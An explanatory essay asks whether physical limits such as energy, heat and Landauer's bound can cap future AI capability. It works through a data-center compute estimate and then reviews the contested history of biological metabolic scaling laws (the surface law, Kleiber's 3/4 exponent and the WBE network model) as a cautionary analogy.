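# Can physical scaling arguments bound what future AI can do?

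## What a physical ceiling on AI is and how one is calculated

A physical ceiling on artificial intelligence (AI) is a claimed upper limit on how well AI systems can perform, derived from the laws of physics and premises about how the systems work. Every computer uses energy, gives off heat and takes time to move data, and physical law constrains all three. Estimates of where the limit lies differ enormously. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist who developed methods for running AI models in less memory, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that digital computation is close to its physical limits. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note from Forethought, estimates that "effective compute" (computation adjusted for better methods) could grow by about 23 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) with energy gathered on Earth, and by about 32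 with the Sun's entire output.

Dettmers reasons mostly about today's chips and model designs, while Forethought considers how far any future machine could go. This difference explains much of the gap between their answers. Readers need some familiarity with the quantities in a calculation to tell which machines it covers.

### Energy, operations and slopes

Physicists measure energy in joules; lifting a small apple by one metre takes about one joule. Power is the rate at which something uses energy, measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second, and a gigawatt is a billion watts. The city of San Diego draws about 0.8 gigawatts on average, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the hardware and energy behind AI. Electricity bills use the watt-hour, the energy that one watt delivers in an hour, which is 3,600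 joules.

Most of the work a computer does for AI is floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of two numbers. FLOP/s is the rate of operations per second, and FLOP/J is the energy efficiency in operations per joule. Dividing a chip's FLOP/s by its power in watts gives its FLOP/J, because a watt is one joule per second.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, need these operations at two stages. In training, computers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that a recent training run for a frontier model takes around 10^26 FLOP. Inference is the use of the finished model, and one chatbot reply takes roughly 10^14 FLOP. A training run therefore takes about as much arithmetic as a trillion replies.

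Many arguments about ceilings depend on how fast one quantity grows with another. In a power law, Y = aM^b, the scaling exponent b determines how fast Y grows with M. If b is 1, doubling M doubles Y. If b is 3/4, the exponent that many biologists report for the resting energy use of animals of body mass M, then a ten-thousandfold increase in M raises Y only a thousandfold. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log Y = log a + b log M, which is the equation of a straight line with slope b. Researchers therefore plot such data on log-log axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by ten, and read the exponent off as the slope. A small error in the slope produces a larger error in Y as the range of M grows. If M increases a millionfold, slopes of 2/3 and 3/4 give values of Y that differ about threefold.

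*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) models AI systems that help to improve themselves. In the simplest version, an ability I grows at the rate dI/dt = aI^p. If p is 1, growth is exponential, which is fast but finite at every date. If p is above 1, I reaches infinity at time T = I(0)^(1−p) / (a(p−1)). Starting from I = 1 with a equal to 1 per year, that takes one year if p is 2 and ten years if p is 1.1. No real system can reach infinity, so if p is above 1, something outside the equation must limit growth. Jafari and colleagues derive caps on the rate of improvement from a site's power, cooling and data traffic and from the minimum energy of computation. They propose to estimate p from logged data, as the slope of log rate against log ability.

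### The chain from power to abilities

Arguments for a ceiling, high or low, nearly all pass through some part of the same chain:

> power × time × FLOP per joule = operations
>
> operations × algorithmic efficiency = effective compute
>
> effective compute → abilities

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new training method matches last year's result with a tenth of the operations, effective compute rises tenfold without new hardware. The first two lines are multiplications, so the orders of magnitude of their factors add. The arrow in the third line represents a relation that researchers measure on tests but nobody has derived from physics.

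Electricity supply and heat both constrain the first factor, power. Practically all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so scaling computation means scaling energy use and heat output together. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) makes this point for the planet as a whole. A data center cannot run more watts of hardware than its cooling system can remove, even if the grid could supply more power.

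Landauer's limit constrains FLOP per joule. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Ordinary chips erase bits with every operation, so this minimum heat implies a maximum number of operations per joule. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits on this scale as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". The maximum does not apply to reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and so has no such minimum heat per step.

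Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between memory and the units that compute. Like Landauer's limit, it affects FLOP per joule. Chipmakers advertise peak operations per second, but a real workload achieves only some share of that peak, called its utilization. When data arrives from memory too slowly, the arithmetic units wait while the chip keeps drawing power, and moving the data also uses energy. Delivered FLOP per joule can therefore be well below the figure on the data sheet. Dan Fu, who leads Together AI's work on low-level chip software, bases his reply to the claim that hardware is near its limits on this gap. In a post that the company's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes, he argues that developers vastly underuse the chips they already have. Peak FLOP/s has also become somewhat less accepted as a measure for comparing chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*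 lists a November 2026 index that compares chips for inference by their memory and their communication with one another as well.

Physical law does much less to limit algorithmic efficiency, which accounts for more than half of Forethought's 23 orders of magnitude. Mathematics sometimes provides a bound. For example, no method can multiply two large numbers in less time than it takes to read them, and the best known methods come close to that limit for very long numbers. Nobody has a comparable bound for writing a program or planning an experiment.

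The last link depends on how one measures ability. Jafari and colleagues use falling error rates on a fixed set of tests, and they rightly list the choice of measure among their framework's limitations. If I grows exponentially, log I grows linearly, so an analyst using I could report acceleration while one using log I could report steady progress in the same systems.

### Laws, optima and trends

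Writers use "limit" to mean a fundamental limit, an engineering obstacle, or an extrapolated trend. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014), a review of what constrains computer hardware, distinguishes the three, and most claims about limits on AI can be sorted the same way.

A law of nature applies to every machine that meets its conditions. Landauer's limit is one example, and the speed of light, which caps how fast a signal can cross a chip, is another. A limit can follow from a law and still be of no practical use. Markov cites two calculations from basic physics that put the end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, 150 and 600 years away. The semiconductor industry's consensus at the time was 10 to 20 years, for technical and economic reasons. Markov calls limits like the two from basic physics loose, because real machines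 come nowhere near them, and says reasonably tight limits are rare.

An optimum for a given design is the best that engineers can do while keeping certain features fixed, so it depends on which features they fix. For example, chips in 2014 ran at 0.5 to 2 volts, while the floor for their kind of transistor is about 0.2 volts. Circuits that run near the floor may use a hundredth of the energy, but they are slower, so the minimum energy use depends on how much speed engineers require. For the energy efficiency of AI chips, Forethought gives an optimum of roughly a 200-fold improvement within the current type of technology, and a law-based limit of about a three million-fold improvement, set by Landauer's limit.

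A trend extended forward is the weakest of these, though it often looks the most exact. Industry forecasters once expected processors to run at 10 gigahertz by the 45-nanometer generation of transistor manufacturing, but they ran at 3 to 4. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, but no law guarantees that this growth will continue to 2035. Likewise, a flattening curve does not reveal a law, since the cause may be limited funding or a technique that engineers have exhausted and will replace.

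Deriving a specific ceiling from a physical law usually takes a design assumption, which is a premise about how a system is built that the laws of physics do not require. For example, the largest power plant in the United States has a capacity of around 7 gigawatts, and Ostrovsky notes that training a frontier model could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade if trends continue. The plant's capacity is a ceiling only if a training run has to draw on a single plant, and a company could instead link several data centers by optical fiber. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* cites a study that outlines such a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. Linking the sites adds delay and requires more equipment, but these are matters of engineering and price.

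To test whether a ceiling depends on a design assumption, one can try to describe a machine that drops the assumption and breaks no physical law. If such a machine can be described, the ceiling applies only to designs that make the assumption. It may still hold for decades, because the alternative may be impossible to build in practice or too expensive. Markov concludes that understanding a limit's assumptions is a key to getting around it.

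### One gigawatt for a hundred days

A data center with one gigawatt of computing hardware makes a convenient worked example, and such sites now exist. Epoch AI estimates that the largest, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, had about 1.04 gigawatts of "IT power" in November 2026. IT power covers the computing equipment and leaves out cooling, which typically adds 20 to 40 percent at peak. It is also a capacity, and a site need not draw all of it all the time. Suppose that this one does, for 100 days:

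> 10^9 joules per second × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10^15 joules
>
> 8.6 × 10^15 joules × 10^12 FLOP per joule ≈ 9 × 10^27 FLOP

The energy follows from the definition of the watt, but the 10^12 delivered FLOP per joule is an assumption and the source of most of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the most efficient AI chips of 2024 at 1.4 to 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule at peak in 16-bit arithmetic, and efficiency has since kept improving by about 40 percent a year. A whole site gives a better check, because the chips share its power with networks, ordinary processors and other equipment. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis with about 0.95 gigawatts of IT power, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, an Nvidia model that peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s. That is 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule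 at peak, so delivering 10^12 requires a utilization of a little over 60 percent. Large training runs often achieve less, which makes the assumed figure somewhat generous, but arithmetic on shorter numbers uses less energy per operation and would raise the achievable figure.

Changing that one assumption moves the answer a long way:

| FLOP per joule | Basis | FLOP from 1 gigawatt in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
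| 5 × 10^10 | One chatbot reply, from Ostrovsky's figures | 4 × 10^26 |
| 10^12 | The assumption above | 9 × 10^27 |
| 10^13 | Forethought's figure for present chips | 9 × 10^28 |
| 3 × 10^19 | Forethought's estimate of the Landauer limit for chips that erase bits | 3 × 10^35 |

The top row is 10^14 operations divided by the 0.6 watt-hours (about 2,200 joules) that a reply to a 100-word prompt consumes. The result is low partly because the 0.6 watt-hours include a share of the energy used to develop the model. The bottom row is based on a physical law and an estimate of how many bits a chip must erase per operation.

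At 10^12 FLOP per joule, the site performs 10^21 operations per second and could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 28 hours. Companies do not appear to use their capacity for single runs of the maximum size. Figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) indicate that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP. That count includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. A site can also serve many customers and run many jobs at once, and AI companies use many times as much computation on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run, according to Ostrovsky. The figure of 9 × 10^27 FLOP is therefore an upper bound on what one such site could put into a model in 100 days at the assumed efficiency, but it is a poor forecast of actual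 use.

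## How biologists derived metabolic scaling from geometry and transport

Animals, like computers, have to take in energy, move supplies to where they are needed and get rid of heat. Biologists have derived limits on animals from these facts since the 1830s and have had measurements to compare them with for nearly as long. These derivations concern the basal metabolic rate B, the energy an animal uses per second at rest, fasting and at a comfortable temperature. B rises with body mass M as B = aM^b, and biologists disagree about the exponent b.

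*Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems* (Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) traces metabolic measurements back to 1783, when Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace put a guinea pig in a basket surrounded by ice. The ice that melted in ten hours corresponds to a heat output of about 3.7 watts.

### The surface law

The oldest derivation is about heat. An animal that stays at a constant temperature must lose heat as fast as it produces it, and it loses most of that heat through its surface. If two animals have the same shape and one is twice as long, the longer one has four times the surface and eight times the volume. In general, for length L:

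> B ∝ surface ∝ L², and M ∝ volume ∝ L³, so B ∝ M^(2/3)

In 1838, Sarrus and Rameaux proposed in France, on theoretical grounds, that an animal's heat production is proportional to its surface area. Physiologists later called this the surface law, and many credited it to Max Rubner, whose measurements on dogs in 1883 seemed to confirm it. By 1901 another German physiologist, Voit, had compiled a table in which animals of many species produced about 50 watts per square meter of skin.

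Physics requires heat loss to balance heat production in an animal, as in a computer, but the exponent of 2/3 depends on further assumptions. Heat loss is roughly hA(T_skin − T_air), where A is the surface area and h measures how easily heat passes from the skin to the surroundings. The metabolic rate B is proportional to A only if h and the temperature difference are the same in animals of every size. Replacing A with M^(2/3), where M is body mass, also assumes that large and small animals have the same shape and density.

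Kleiber (1932), in *Body Size and Metabolism*, collected evidence that animals' insulation varies greatly, even within a species. In an experiment from the 1880s, Hoesslin raised two dogs from one litter, one at 32°C and the other at 5°C. After 88 days, the coat of the dog in the cold weighed 129 grams and its brother's weighed 36. The dog in the cold had a metabolic rate only 12 percent higher than its brother's. With equal insulation, the difference would have been several hundred percent.

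However, insulation cannot make up for every difference in size. Kleiber calculated that a 60-gram mouse producing as much heat per gram as a steer would need a covering 20 centimeters thick to stay as warm as the steer, whose covering was equivalent to one centimeter of fur. Heat loss therefore rules out some combinations of size and metabolic rate, but it is consistent with a range of exponents.

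Surface area was also hard to measure. Skin stretches and folds, and a curled-up cat exposes less of it than a walking one. Whitfield (2006), in *Moving the Line*, recounts that some biologists left out rabbits' ears because the remaining area fitted the surface law better. When three investigators applied the same technique to a rabbit, their answers varied by 60 percent.

### Kleiber's exponent

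The animal scientist Max Kleiber proposed relating metabolic rate to body weight instead of surface area. He divided the metabolic rates of 13 groups of mammals and birds, from 0.15-kilogram ring doves to 679-kilogram steers, by various powers of their weight. The right power should give about the same result for large and small animals. With the 0.74 power, the results varied by about 8 percent around their mean, compared with 24 percent for the 2/3 power and 80 percent for weight itself. The six groups of larger animals averaged 57 watts per square meter of skin and the six groups of smaller ones averaged 32, although the surface law predicts equal values.

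Kleiber judged the data inadequate for a firm choice between exponents of 2/3 and 3/4. The best-fit exponent fell to 0.73 when he left out the cattle and sheep. He mainly wanted physiologists to agree on one power of body weight so they could compare their results.

Other early figures were similar for mammals. Samuel Brody, who ran a large program of such measurements in Missouri, published a line from mouse to elephant in 1934 with a slope of 0.73. His 1932 analysis with a colleague gave 0.734 for mammals but only 0.64 for birds, according to Ilker and colleagues. Kleiber nevertheless later popularized a single exponent of 3/4. He saw little point in arguing over 0.734 or 0.75, and 3/4 was easier to work out on a slide rule because one could cube the weight and take the square root twice. Multiplying the result by 70 gives kilocalories per day for a weight in kilograms, or about 1,800 for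 a person of 76 kilograms.

Rounding the exponent from 0.734 to 0.75 was harmless for feeding livestock. Even between a mouse and an elephant, the two exponents give answers only about 20 percent apart. But 3/4, unlike 0.734, looks like a number that geometry ought to explain. In 1960 the physiologist Axel Hemmingsen reported that lines with a slope of 3/4 fitted warm-blooded animals, cold-blooded animals and single-celled organisms reasonably well, though each group needed a line at a different height. The 3/4 exponent became standard under the name "Kleiber's law", although it had no theoretical basis, as Clarke (2025) points out in *The contribution of metabolic theory to ecology*.

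### The WBE model

Kleiber had suspected that oxygen transport explained the scaling. He noted that a liter of blood delivers about the same amount of oxygen in large and small animals, and that a horse's capillaries, the finest blood vessels, are about as wide as a guinea pig's. If each heartbeat moves a volume of blood proportional to body mass M, and the pulse slows as M^(−1/4), as his figures suggested, then blood flow grows as M^(3/4). He had no explanation for the −1/4 exponent.

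In 1997 the physicist Geoffrey West and the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist published a theory, known as the WBE model, that derives the exponent from the shape of the network of blood vessels. *Life's Universal Scaling Laws* (West and Brown, 2004) reduces the theory to three postulates: the network reaches every part of the body, its smallest branches are the same size in all the species compared, and natural selection has minimized the energy needed to distribute supplies. The calculation also depends on premises that this list leaves implicit. *Demystifying the West, Brown & Enquist model of the allometry of metabolism* (Etienne, Apol and Olff, 2006) rebuilds the model and states its assumptions explicitly, and the table below largely follows that version. "Anatomy" here includes how organs work.

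| Premise | What it contributes | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Vessels branch level by level, from one aorta to many capillaries | Levels that one can count and add up | Anatomy |
| Blood does not compress, and none is lost on the way | The same total flow at every level | Physics |
| A liter of blood delivers the same oxygen in animals of every size | B ∝ blood flow | Anatomy |
| Capillaries have the same size and flow speed in every species | Blood flow ∝ number of capillaries | Anatomy |
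| The network fills the body at every level | Length ratio n^(−1/3) | Geometry, plus an assumption about anatomy |
| Branching preserves total cross-sectional area | Radius ratio n^(−1/2) | Wave physics, plus an assumption that evolution minimizes pumping cost |
| Blood volume is proportional to body mass | Converts blood volume into M | Anatomy |

Let N be the number of capillaries. Each capillary carries the same blood flow, and each liter of blood delivers the same amount of oxygen, so the metabolic rate B is proportional to N. The rest of the derivation determines how many capillaries an animal of a given mass can have.

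Suppose every vessel splits into n smaller ones. In the model, a vessel of length l serves a region about l across, with a volume proportional to l³. If the regions at each level together fill the same volume, each branch serves 1/n of its parent's region, so its length is n^(−1/3) times its parent's, or about 79 percent if n is 2.

If n equal branches together have the same cross-sectional area as their parent, each has 1/n of the parent's area. Each branch's radius is therefore n^(−1/2) times the parent's, or about 71 percent of it when n is 2.

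**Blood volume.** The volume of blood at one level is the number of vessels times their cross-sectional area times their length. One level closer to the heart, there are 1/n as many vessels, each has n times the area and each is n^(1/3) times as long. The first two factors cancel, so each level contains n^(1/3) times as much blood as the next one down, or 26 percent more if n is 2. If there are K splits between the aorta and the capillaries, N = n^K, and the aorta contains n^(K/3) = N^(1/3) times as much blood as all the capillaries together. The capillaries' own volume is proportional to N, because they are all the same size. For a network with many levels, the sum over all of them is a fixed multiple of the volume in the aorta:

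> blood volume ∝ N × N^(1/3) = N^(4/3)

**Metabolic rate.** Blood volume is proportional to body mass, so M ∝ N^(4/3) and N ∝ M^(3/4). Since B ∝ N:

> B ∝ M^(3/4)

In effect, each capillary needs a thread of blood that reaches back to the heart, and the thread is longer in a larger animal. An animal with 1,000 times as many capillaries has threads ten times as long, so it needs 10,000 times as much blood. Because blood is a constant share of body mass, the animal must also weigh 10,000 times as much, which leaves it with a tenth as many capillaries per gram. The same ratios give other exponents. For example, the aorta's radius is proportional to N^(1/2), and therefore to M^(3/8).

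The 3/4 exponent depends heavily on how vessel radius changes at each split. Blood moves through the large arteries in pulses, and part of each pulse wave reflects at a junction, wasting energy, unless the total cross-sectional area is the same on both sides. In small vessels friction damps the pulse, and the radius ratio that takes the least energy for steady flow is n^(−1/3), where n is the number of branches at each split. If that ratio applied throughout the network, every level would contain the same amount of blood, and metabolic rate B would be roughly proportional to body mass M. West and Brown therefore call the dominance of pulsing flow crucial to deriving the exponent. They calculate that a mammal of about one gram would have a heartbeat but no pulse, and note that the smallest shrews are close to that mass.

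Real mammals have both kinds of vessel, so blood volume is the sum of a term in N^(4/3) and a term in N. The N^(4/3) term dominates only in large animals, and the model gives an exponent of exactly 3/4 only at infinite size. Clarke reports that a later calculation from the same model gives about 0.81 for mammals of ordinary size.

Conservation of mass is the only premise in the table that holds for every possible animal. The others are design assumptions, though some have good support. In mammals and birds, for instance, measured blood volume grows almost exactly in proportion to body mass. The claim that minimizing energy leads to area-preserving branching is harder to check. Etienne and colleagues consider it unsubstantiated, so they assume such branching as a fact of geometry. They also show that the network does not have to be a true fractal, which would have the same ratios at every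 level. Whether the exponent follows from the premises is a separate question from how the model's predictions compare with data.

### A derivation with fewer details

In 1999, Jayanth Banavar, Amos Maritan and Andrea Rinaldo derived the 3/4 exponent without relying on pulses, capillaries or fixed ratios between vessels. Their model has a source, such as the heart, and many sites that are spread evenly through the body and consume supplies at the same rate. Links between neighboring sites carry the fluid.

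Banavar and colleagues assume that the volume of blood is proportional to the sum of the flows along all the links, and that evolution has made this sum as small as possible. The sum is smallest when fluid takes the most direct route to each site and the network has no loops. Fluid bound for a site k links away then counts k times in the sum, once for each link that it crosses. In three dimensions, the number of sites at distance k grows as k². If the farthest site is κ links from the source:

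> B ∝ number of sites ∝ sum of k² ∝ κ³
>
> blood volume ∝ sum of k × k² ∝ κ⁴

B is therefore proportional to the 3/4 power of blood volume, and to M^(3/4) if blood volume is again proportional to mass. For example, doubling κ gives eight times as many sites but requires sixteen times as much blood.

The argument is more general than the WBE model, but it implicitly assumes that blood takes the same time to cross every link. The volume of blood in a vessel equals the flow through it multiplied by the time the blood takes to cross it, so without this assumption, total volume would not be proportional to the sum of the flows. Ilker and colleagues show this by adding lengths and radii to the model. The original model is also difficult to compare with anatomy because it does not describe actual vessels.

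In both derivations, the 3 in the exponent 3/4 comes from the dimensions of the body, and the 4 comes from adding one more for the distance the blood travels. *Exploration of Network Scaling* (2012) describes the general result that an efficient network in D dimensions has an exponent of at most D/(D + 1). In this form the law is a physical ceiling, because a network with less direct routes would need more blood for the same delivery. A nearly flat organism would have an exponent of at most 2/3, the same as under the surface law but for a different reason. An exponent alone therefore cannot identify the mechanism behind it, and a measured value of 3/4 would fit pulsing arteries as well as it fits the sites and links of Banavar and colleagues.

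### From a mouse to an elephant

A 4-tonne elephant weighs 200,000 times as much as a 20-gram mouse. By Kleiber's formula, the mouse uses about 0.18 watts at rest. Starting from that figure, the competing exponents predict:

| Rule | Exponent | Increase from mouse to elephant | Elephant's resting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface law | 2/3 | 3,400-fold | 620 watts |
| Kleiber's law | 3/4 | 9,500-fold | 1,700 watts |
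| Simple proportionality | 1 | 200,000-fold | 36,000 watts |

Heat loss alone makes the last row implausible. By a common approximation, an animal's surface area in square centimeters is about ten times the 2/3 power of its mass in grams, which gives the elephant about 25 square meters. At 36,000 watts, it would have to shed over 1,400 watts per square meter, nearly 30 times the figure in Voit's table. Under Kleiber's law it would shed only about 68 watts per square meter, and under the surface law about 24.

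The two rival laws differ by a factor of less than three over nearly the whole size range of land mammals, and by a factor of two over the narrower range of Kleiber's own data. A line with the wrong law's slope, drawn through the middle of those data, would be off by only about 40 percent at either end. Differences in diet, climate or measurement methods could hide an error of that size.

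## How the metabolic scaling laws fared against data

Kleiber chose between exponents using data on 13 groups of animals. By the 1990s biologists had compiled basal metabolic rates for about 400 species each of mammals and birds, enough to tell an exponent of 2/3 from one of 3/4.

### Two-thirds or three-quarters

Dodds, Rothman and Weitz (2001), in *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*, took an exponent of 2/3 as the null hypothesis and tested it against the data. For 398 bird species, the fitted exponent was 0.664, which is compatible with 2/3 and would be very unlikely if the true value were 3/4. For 391 mammal species, the exponent was 0.710, and a standard test of the slope rejected both 2/3 and 3/4. No single exponent fit all the mammals. The fitted value was 0.668 for the 357 species under 10 kilograms and 0.877 for the 34 heavier species.

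Dodds and colleagues also checked whether the species' departures from each candidate line rose or fell with body size, as they would if the line had the wrong slope. They found such a trend with a slope of 3/4, in both birds and mammals. With a slope of 2/3 they found no significant trend, even over the full range of mammals, so the two tests give conflicting results for that case. They concluded that no single exponent explains the data on mammals, and they did not propose replacing the 3/4 law with a 2/3 law.

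They also found the older evidence for a 3/4 exponent weaker than its reputation suggests. Brody's 1945 table lists 67 mammals, but 32 of the entries are not raw measurements, and Brody had calculated most of those from earlier equations. Hemmingsen took most of his mammal data from Brody and drew a line with a slope of 0.73 through them because Kleiber and Brody had already reported that slope. Kleiber's own data give different slopes for small and large mammals, 0.667 for the five lightest groups and 0.754 for the eight heaviest, though samples that small prove little.

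The exponent also depends on how biologists measure the animals. *Mammalian basal metabolic rate is proportional to body mass^(2/3)* (White and Seymour, 2003) analyzed 619 species and allowed for body temperature, digestion and relatedness between species. Larger mammals tend to be slightly warmer, and warmth speeds up metabolism, so part of the apparent effect of size is an effect of temperature. Digestion also raises the metabolic rate, and a large grazing animal may still be fermenting its food long after its last meal. Because related species resemble one another, White and Seymour averaged the species within each order, such as rodents. The averages gave an exponent of 0.65 (95 percent confidence interval 0.62 to 0.68), according to Farrell-Gray (2005). *Allometric scaling of mammalian metabolism* (White and Seymour, 2005) reported 0.686 for measurements that met every condition for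 a basal rate, and 0.712 for resting measurements made under looser conditions.

Savage and colleagues (2004), a team that included West, Brown and Enquist, defended the 3/4 exponent. An ordinary fit gives most of the weight to small animals because they make up most of the data. In the data that Dodds and colleagues used, for example, 276 of the 391 mammals weigh under a kilogram. Savage and colleagues instead sorted mammals into size classes and fitted a line to the class averages, so that each class counted equally. Basal metabolic rate then scaled very close to the 3/4 power of body mass, with some deviation among the smallest species.

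The two ways of weighting the points give different slopes because the points follow a curve rather than a straight line. Painter (2005), in *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies lead to a model ...*, showed that the slope increases with body mass in the collections of 391 and 619 species. Kolokotrones and colleagues argued for curvature in 2010, and Price, Weitz and colleagues (2012) point out in *Testing the metabolic theory of ecology* that it accounts for part of the long disagreement. A sample with many mice gives a slope of about 2/3, and one with many livestock gives 3/4 or more. Clarke finds that the curve is clearest below 150 grams, which is close to the median mass of a mammal species, and finds no sign of one in birds, reptiles or fish. After papers arguing for 2/3, for 3/4 and then for neither, *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates* (2020)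 called the search for a single explanation futile.

An exponent near 2/3 would not rescue the surface law in any case. Hulbert (2014), in *A sceptics view*, notes that measured surface areas of mammals and birds grow with exponents anywhere from 0.65 to 0.73, because large and small species differ in shape. The premise that heat escapes equally easily from animals of every size fails too. Large mammals stay comfortable in colder air than small ones can, and a polar bear can rest at −30°C without burning extra energy. Ilker and colleagues report that the gap between skin temperature and the coldest comfortable air grows as about M^0.2, where M is body mass. If the ease of heat loss per unit of skin fell as M^(−0.12), the balance of heat would give:

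> 2/3 + 0.2 − 0.12 ≈ 3/4

Heat loss balances heat production under either exponent. Cold-blooded animals also have exponents below 1, although they have no constant body temperature to maintain.

### The dispute over the network model

Biologists also disputed whether the WBE model implied a slope of 3/4 at all. In 2004 Jan Kozłowski and Marek Konarzewski called the model "mathematically incorrect" and "biologically unjustified". The model assumes that capillaries are the same in every species, which Kozłowski and Konarzewski took to mean that each capillary supplies the same volume of tissue. The number of capillaries would then be proportional to body mass. But the model's geometry makes blood volume grow as the 4/3 power of the number of capillaries, so blood would fill the bodies of large animals.

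Brown, West and Enquist (2005) replied to Kozłowski and Konarzewski in *Yes, West, Brown and Enquist's model of allometric scaling is both mathematically correct ...*, using their critics' numerical example, in which every vessel splits into five. Adding two levels of branching gives 25 times as many capillaries and about 74 times as much blood. Kozłowski and Konarzewski had assumed that the larger animal was 25 times as heavy, which raises blood from 6 to 18 percent of the body. Two more levels would raise it to 53 percent. Brown and colleagues instead assumed that the animal was 74 times as heavy, which keeps blood at a constant share of the body. Since 25 is about the 3/4 power of 74, the number of capillaries then scales as the 3/4 power of body mass, as the model predicts. Each capillary serves about three times as much tissue as in the smaller animal.

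The reply is right on this point, because the model holds the capillary constant and not the tissue around it. But the model then depends on a prediction about anatomy that can be checked, which is that the number of capillaries per gram should fall as M^(−1/4). Dodds and colleagues cite measurements from several regions of muscle in which the exponent ranges from −0.21 to −0.07, so capillary density does fall in larger mammals, but by less than the model requires. They add that not all capillaries are in use at rest, so their number may have more to do with an animal's maximum metabolic rate than with its basal rate.

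Another objection, which has proved harder to answer, is to West, Brown and Enquist's claim that the branching pattern follows from minimizing the energy the heart spends on pumping. Dodds and colleagues repeated the calculation for pulsing blood and found that the equations require vessel walls of negative thickness. Reasonable repairs led to an exponent of 6/7 instead of 3/4. Price and colleagues, including Dodds, later concluded that nobody knows how to set up this minimization for pulsing flow in a whole network. The 3/4 exponent therefore rests on assuming that pulse waves do not reflect at junctions, along with the other premises about geometry.

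Even with those premises, the model gives about 0.81 for mammals of ordinary size, as Van Savage, Eric Deeds and Walter Fontana calculated in 2008. Counting the blood in small vessels as well as large ones gives this approximate relation between body mass M and metabolic rate B, with p and q as constants:

> M = pB^(4/3) + qB

The slope on a log-log plot depends on the ratio of the two terms. It is 0.86 when they are equal, 0.80 when the first is three times the second, and 0.77 when the first is ten times the second. The calculation ignores small vessels by assuming that the network has a very large number of levels, and that assumption fails.

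The correction made the model's fit to basal rates worse. The corrected equation predicts a slope that is steepest for small animals and falls toward 3/4 as size increases. Fitted exponents for mammals are mostly between 0.65 and 0.75, and the slope is shallowest for small mammals and rises with size. Clarke points out that West and Brown reversed their prediction in later papers, arguing that small mammals lose more energy to friction and should therefore have exponents below 3/4. The new prediction matches the data, but this gives the theory little support because it has been used to predict both directions.

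Clarke's own fits can be compared with both versions of the prediction. He considers the field metabolic rate, the average energy use of a free-living animal, a fairer test than the basal rate. Animals spend little time at complete rest, and natural selection acts on how they live.

| Group | Exponent at rest (species) | Exponent in the field (species) |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals over 150 grams | 0.75 (279) | 0.82 (76) |
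| Birds | 0.64 (83) | 0.66 (147) |
| Reptiles | 0.76 (155) | 0.89 (55) |
| Fish | 0.83 (69) | no data |

Resting mammals and reptiles fit an exponent of 3/4, while resting fish and free-living mammals fit 0.81. Birds fit neither value, whether resting or free-living. No single value fits the whole table, but someone who wanted to confirm the model could pick a version and a group that agree.

Price and colleagues recommended testing the premises directly and collected the available measurements of blood vessels. The table below combines their findings with the capillary counts above.

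| Premise for mammals | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Capillaries are the same size in every species | They get slightly larger, roughly as M^(1/12) |
| Every vessel splits into the same number of branches | The number varies, and large vessels have side branches |
| Vessel lengths shrink so that the network fills the body at every level | Lengths in humans, pigs, dogs, cats and rats depart significantly from the rule |
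| Total cross-section stays constant in large vessels and grows in small ones | Supported in networks with many levels, less so in others |
| Capillaries per gram fall as M^(−1/4) | They fall more slowly in the muscles measured |

Anatomists had not tested every premise by 2012. For instance, few studies had reported how much vessels at the same level differ. An exponent near 3/4 is weak evidence for the premises, because several of them could be somewhat wrong and their errors could cancel out.

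### Plants, microbes and flat animals

West, Brown and Enquist extended the theory to plants, whose stems and leaves also form a branching network. In 2006, Peter Reich and colleagues measured respiration in about 500 seedlings and saplings from 43 species and found that it scaled with mass to a power of about 1. *Study challenges metabolic scaling law* (Phillips 2006) reports their explanation and Enquist's reply. Plants grown outdoors and in the laboratory respired at different rates for the same mass, but within each group respiration was proportional to mass. A single relation between respiration and nitrogen content fitted both groups. Reich concluded that nitrogen limits respiration in plants, and that the supply network matters less because leaves exchange gases by diffusion.

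Enquist replied that the theory predicts an exponent near 1 for very small plants. The plant version of the theory derives the 3/4 exponent from the fact that a tree's branches must thicken faster than they lengthen, or they will give way under their own weight. Seedlings do not face that constraint. Later evidence partly supports him. Price and colleagues report that the plant data curve in the direction he described, with small plants respiring less than a 3/4 line would predict. But this defense gives up the claim that a single exponent holds for all plants. Karl Niklas, a plant biologist who accepted the underlying theory, told Phillips that the exponent changes with size and that "therefore there is no 'universal' scaling exponent".

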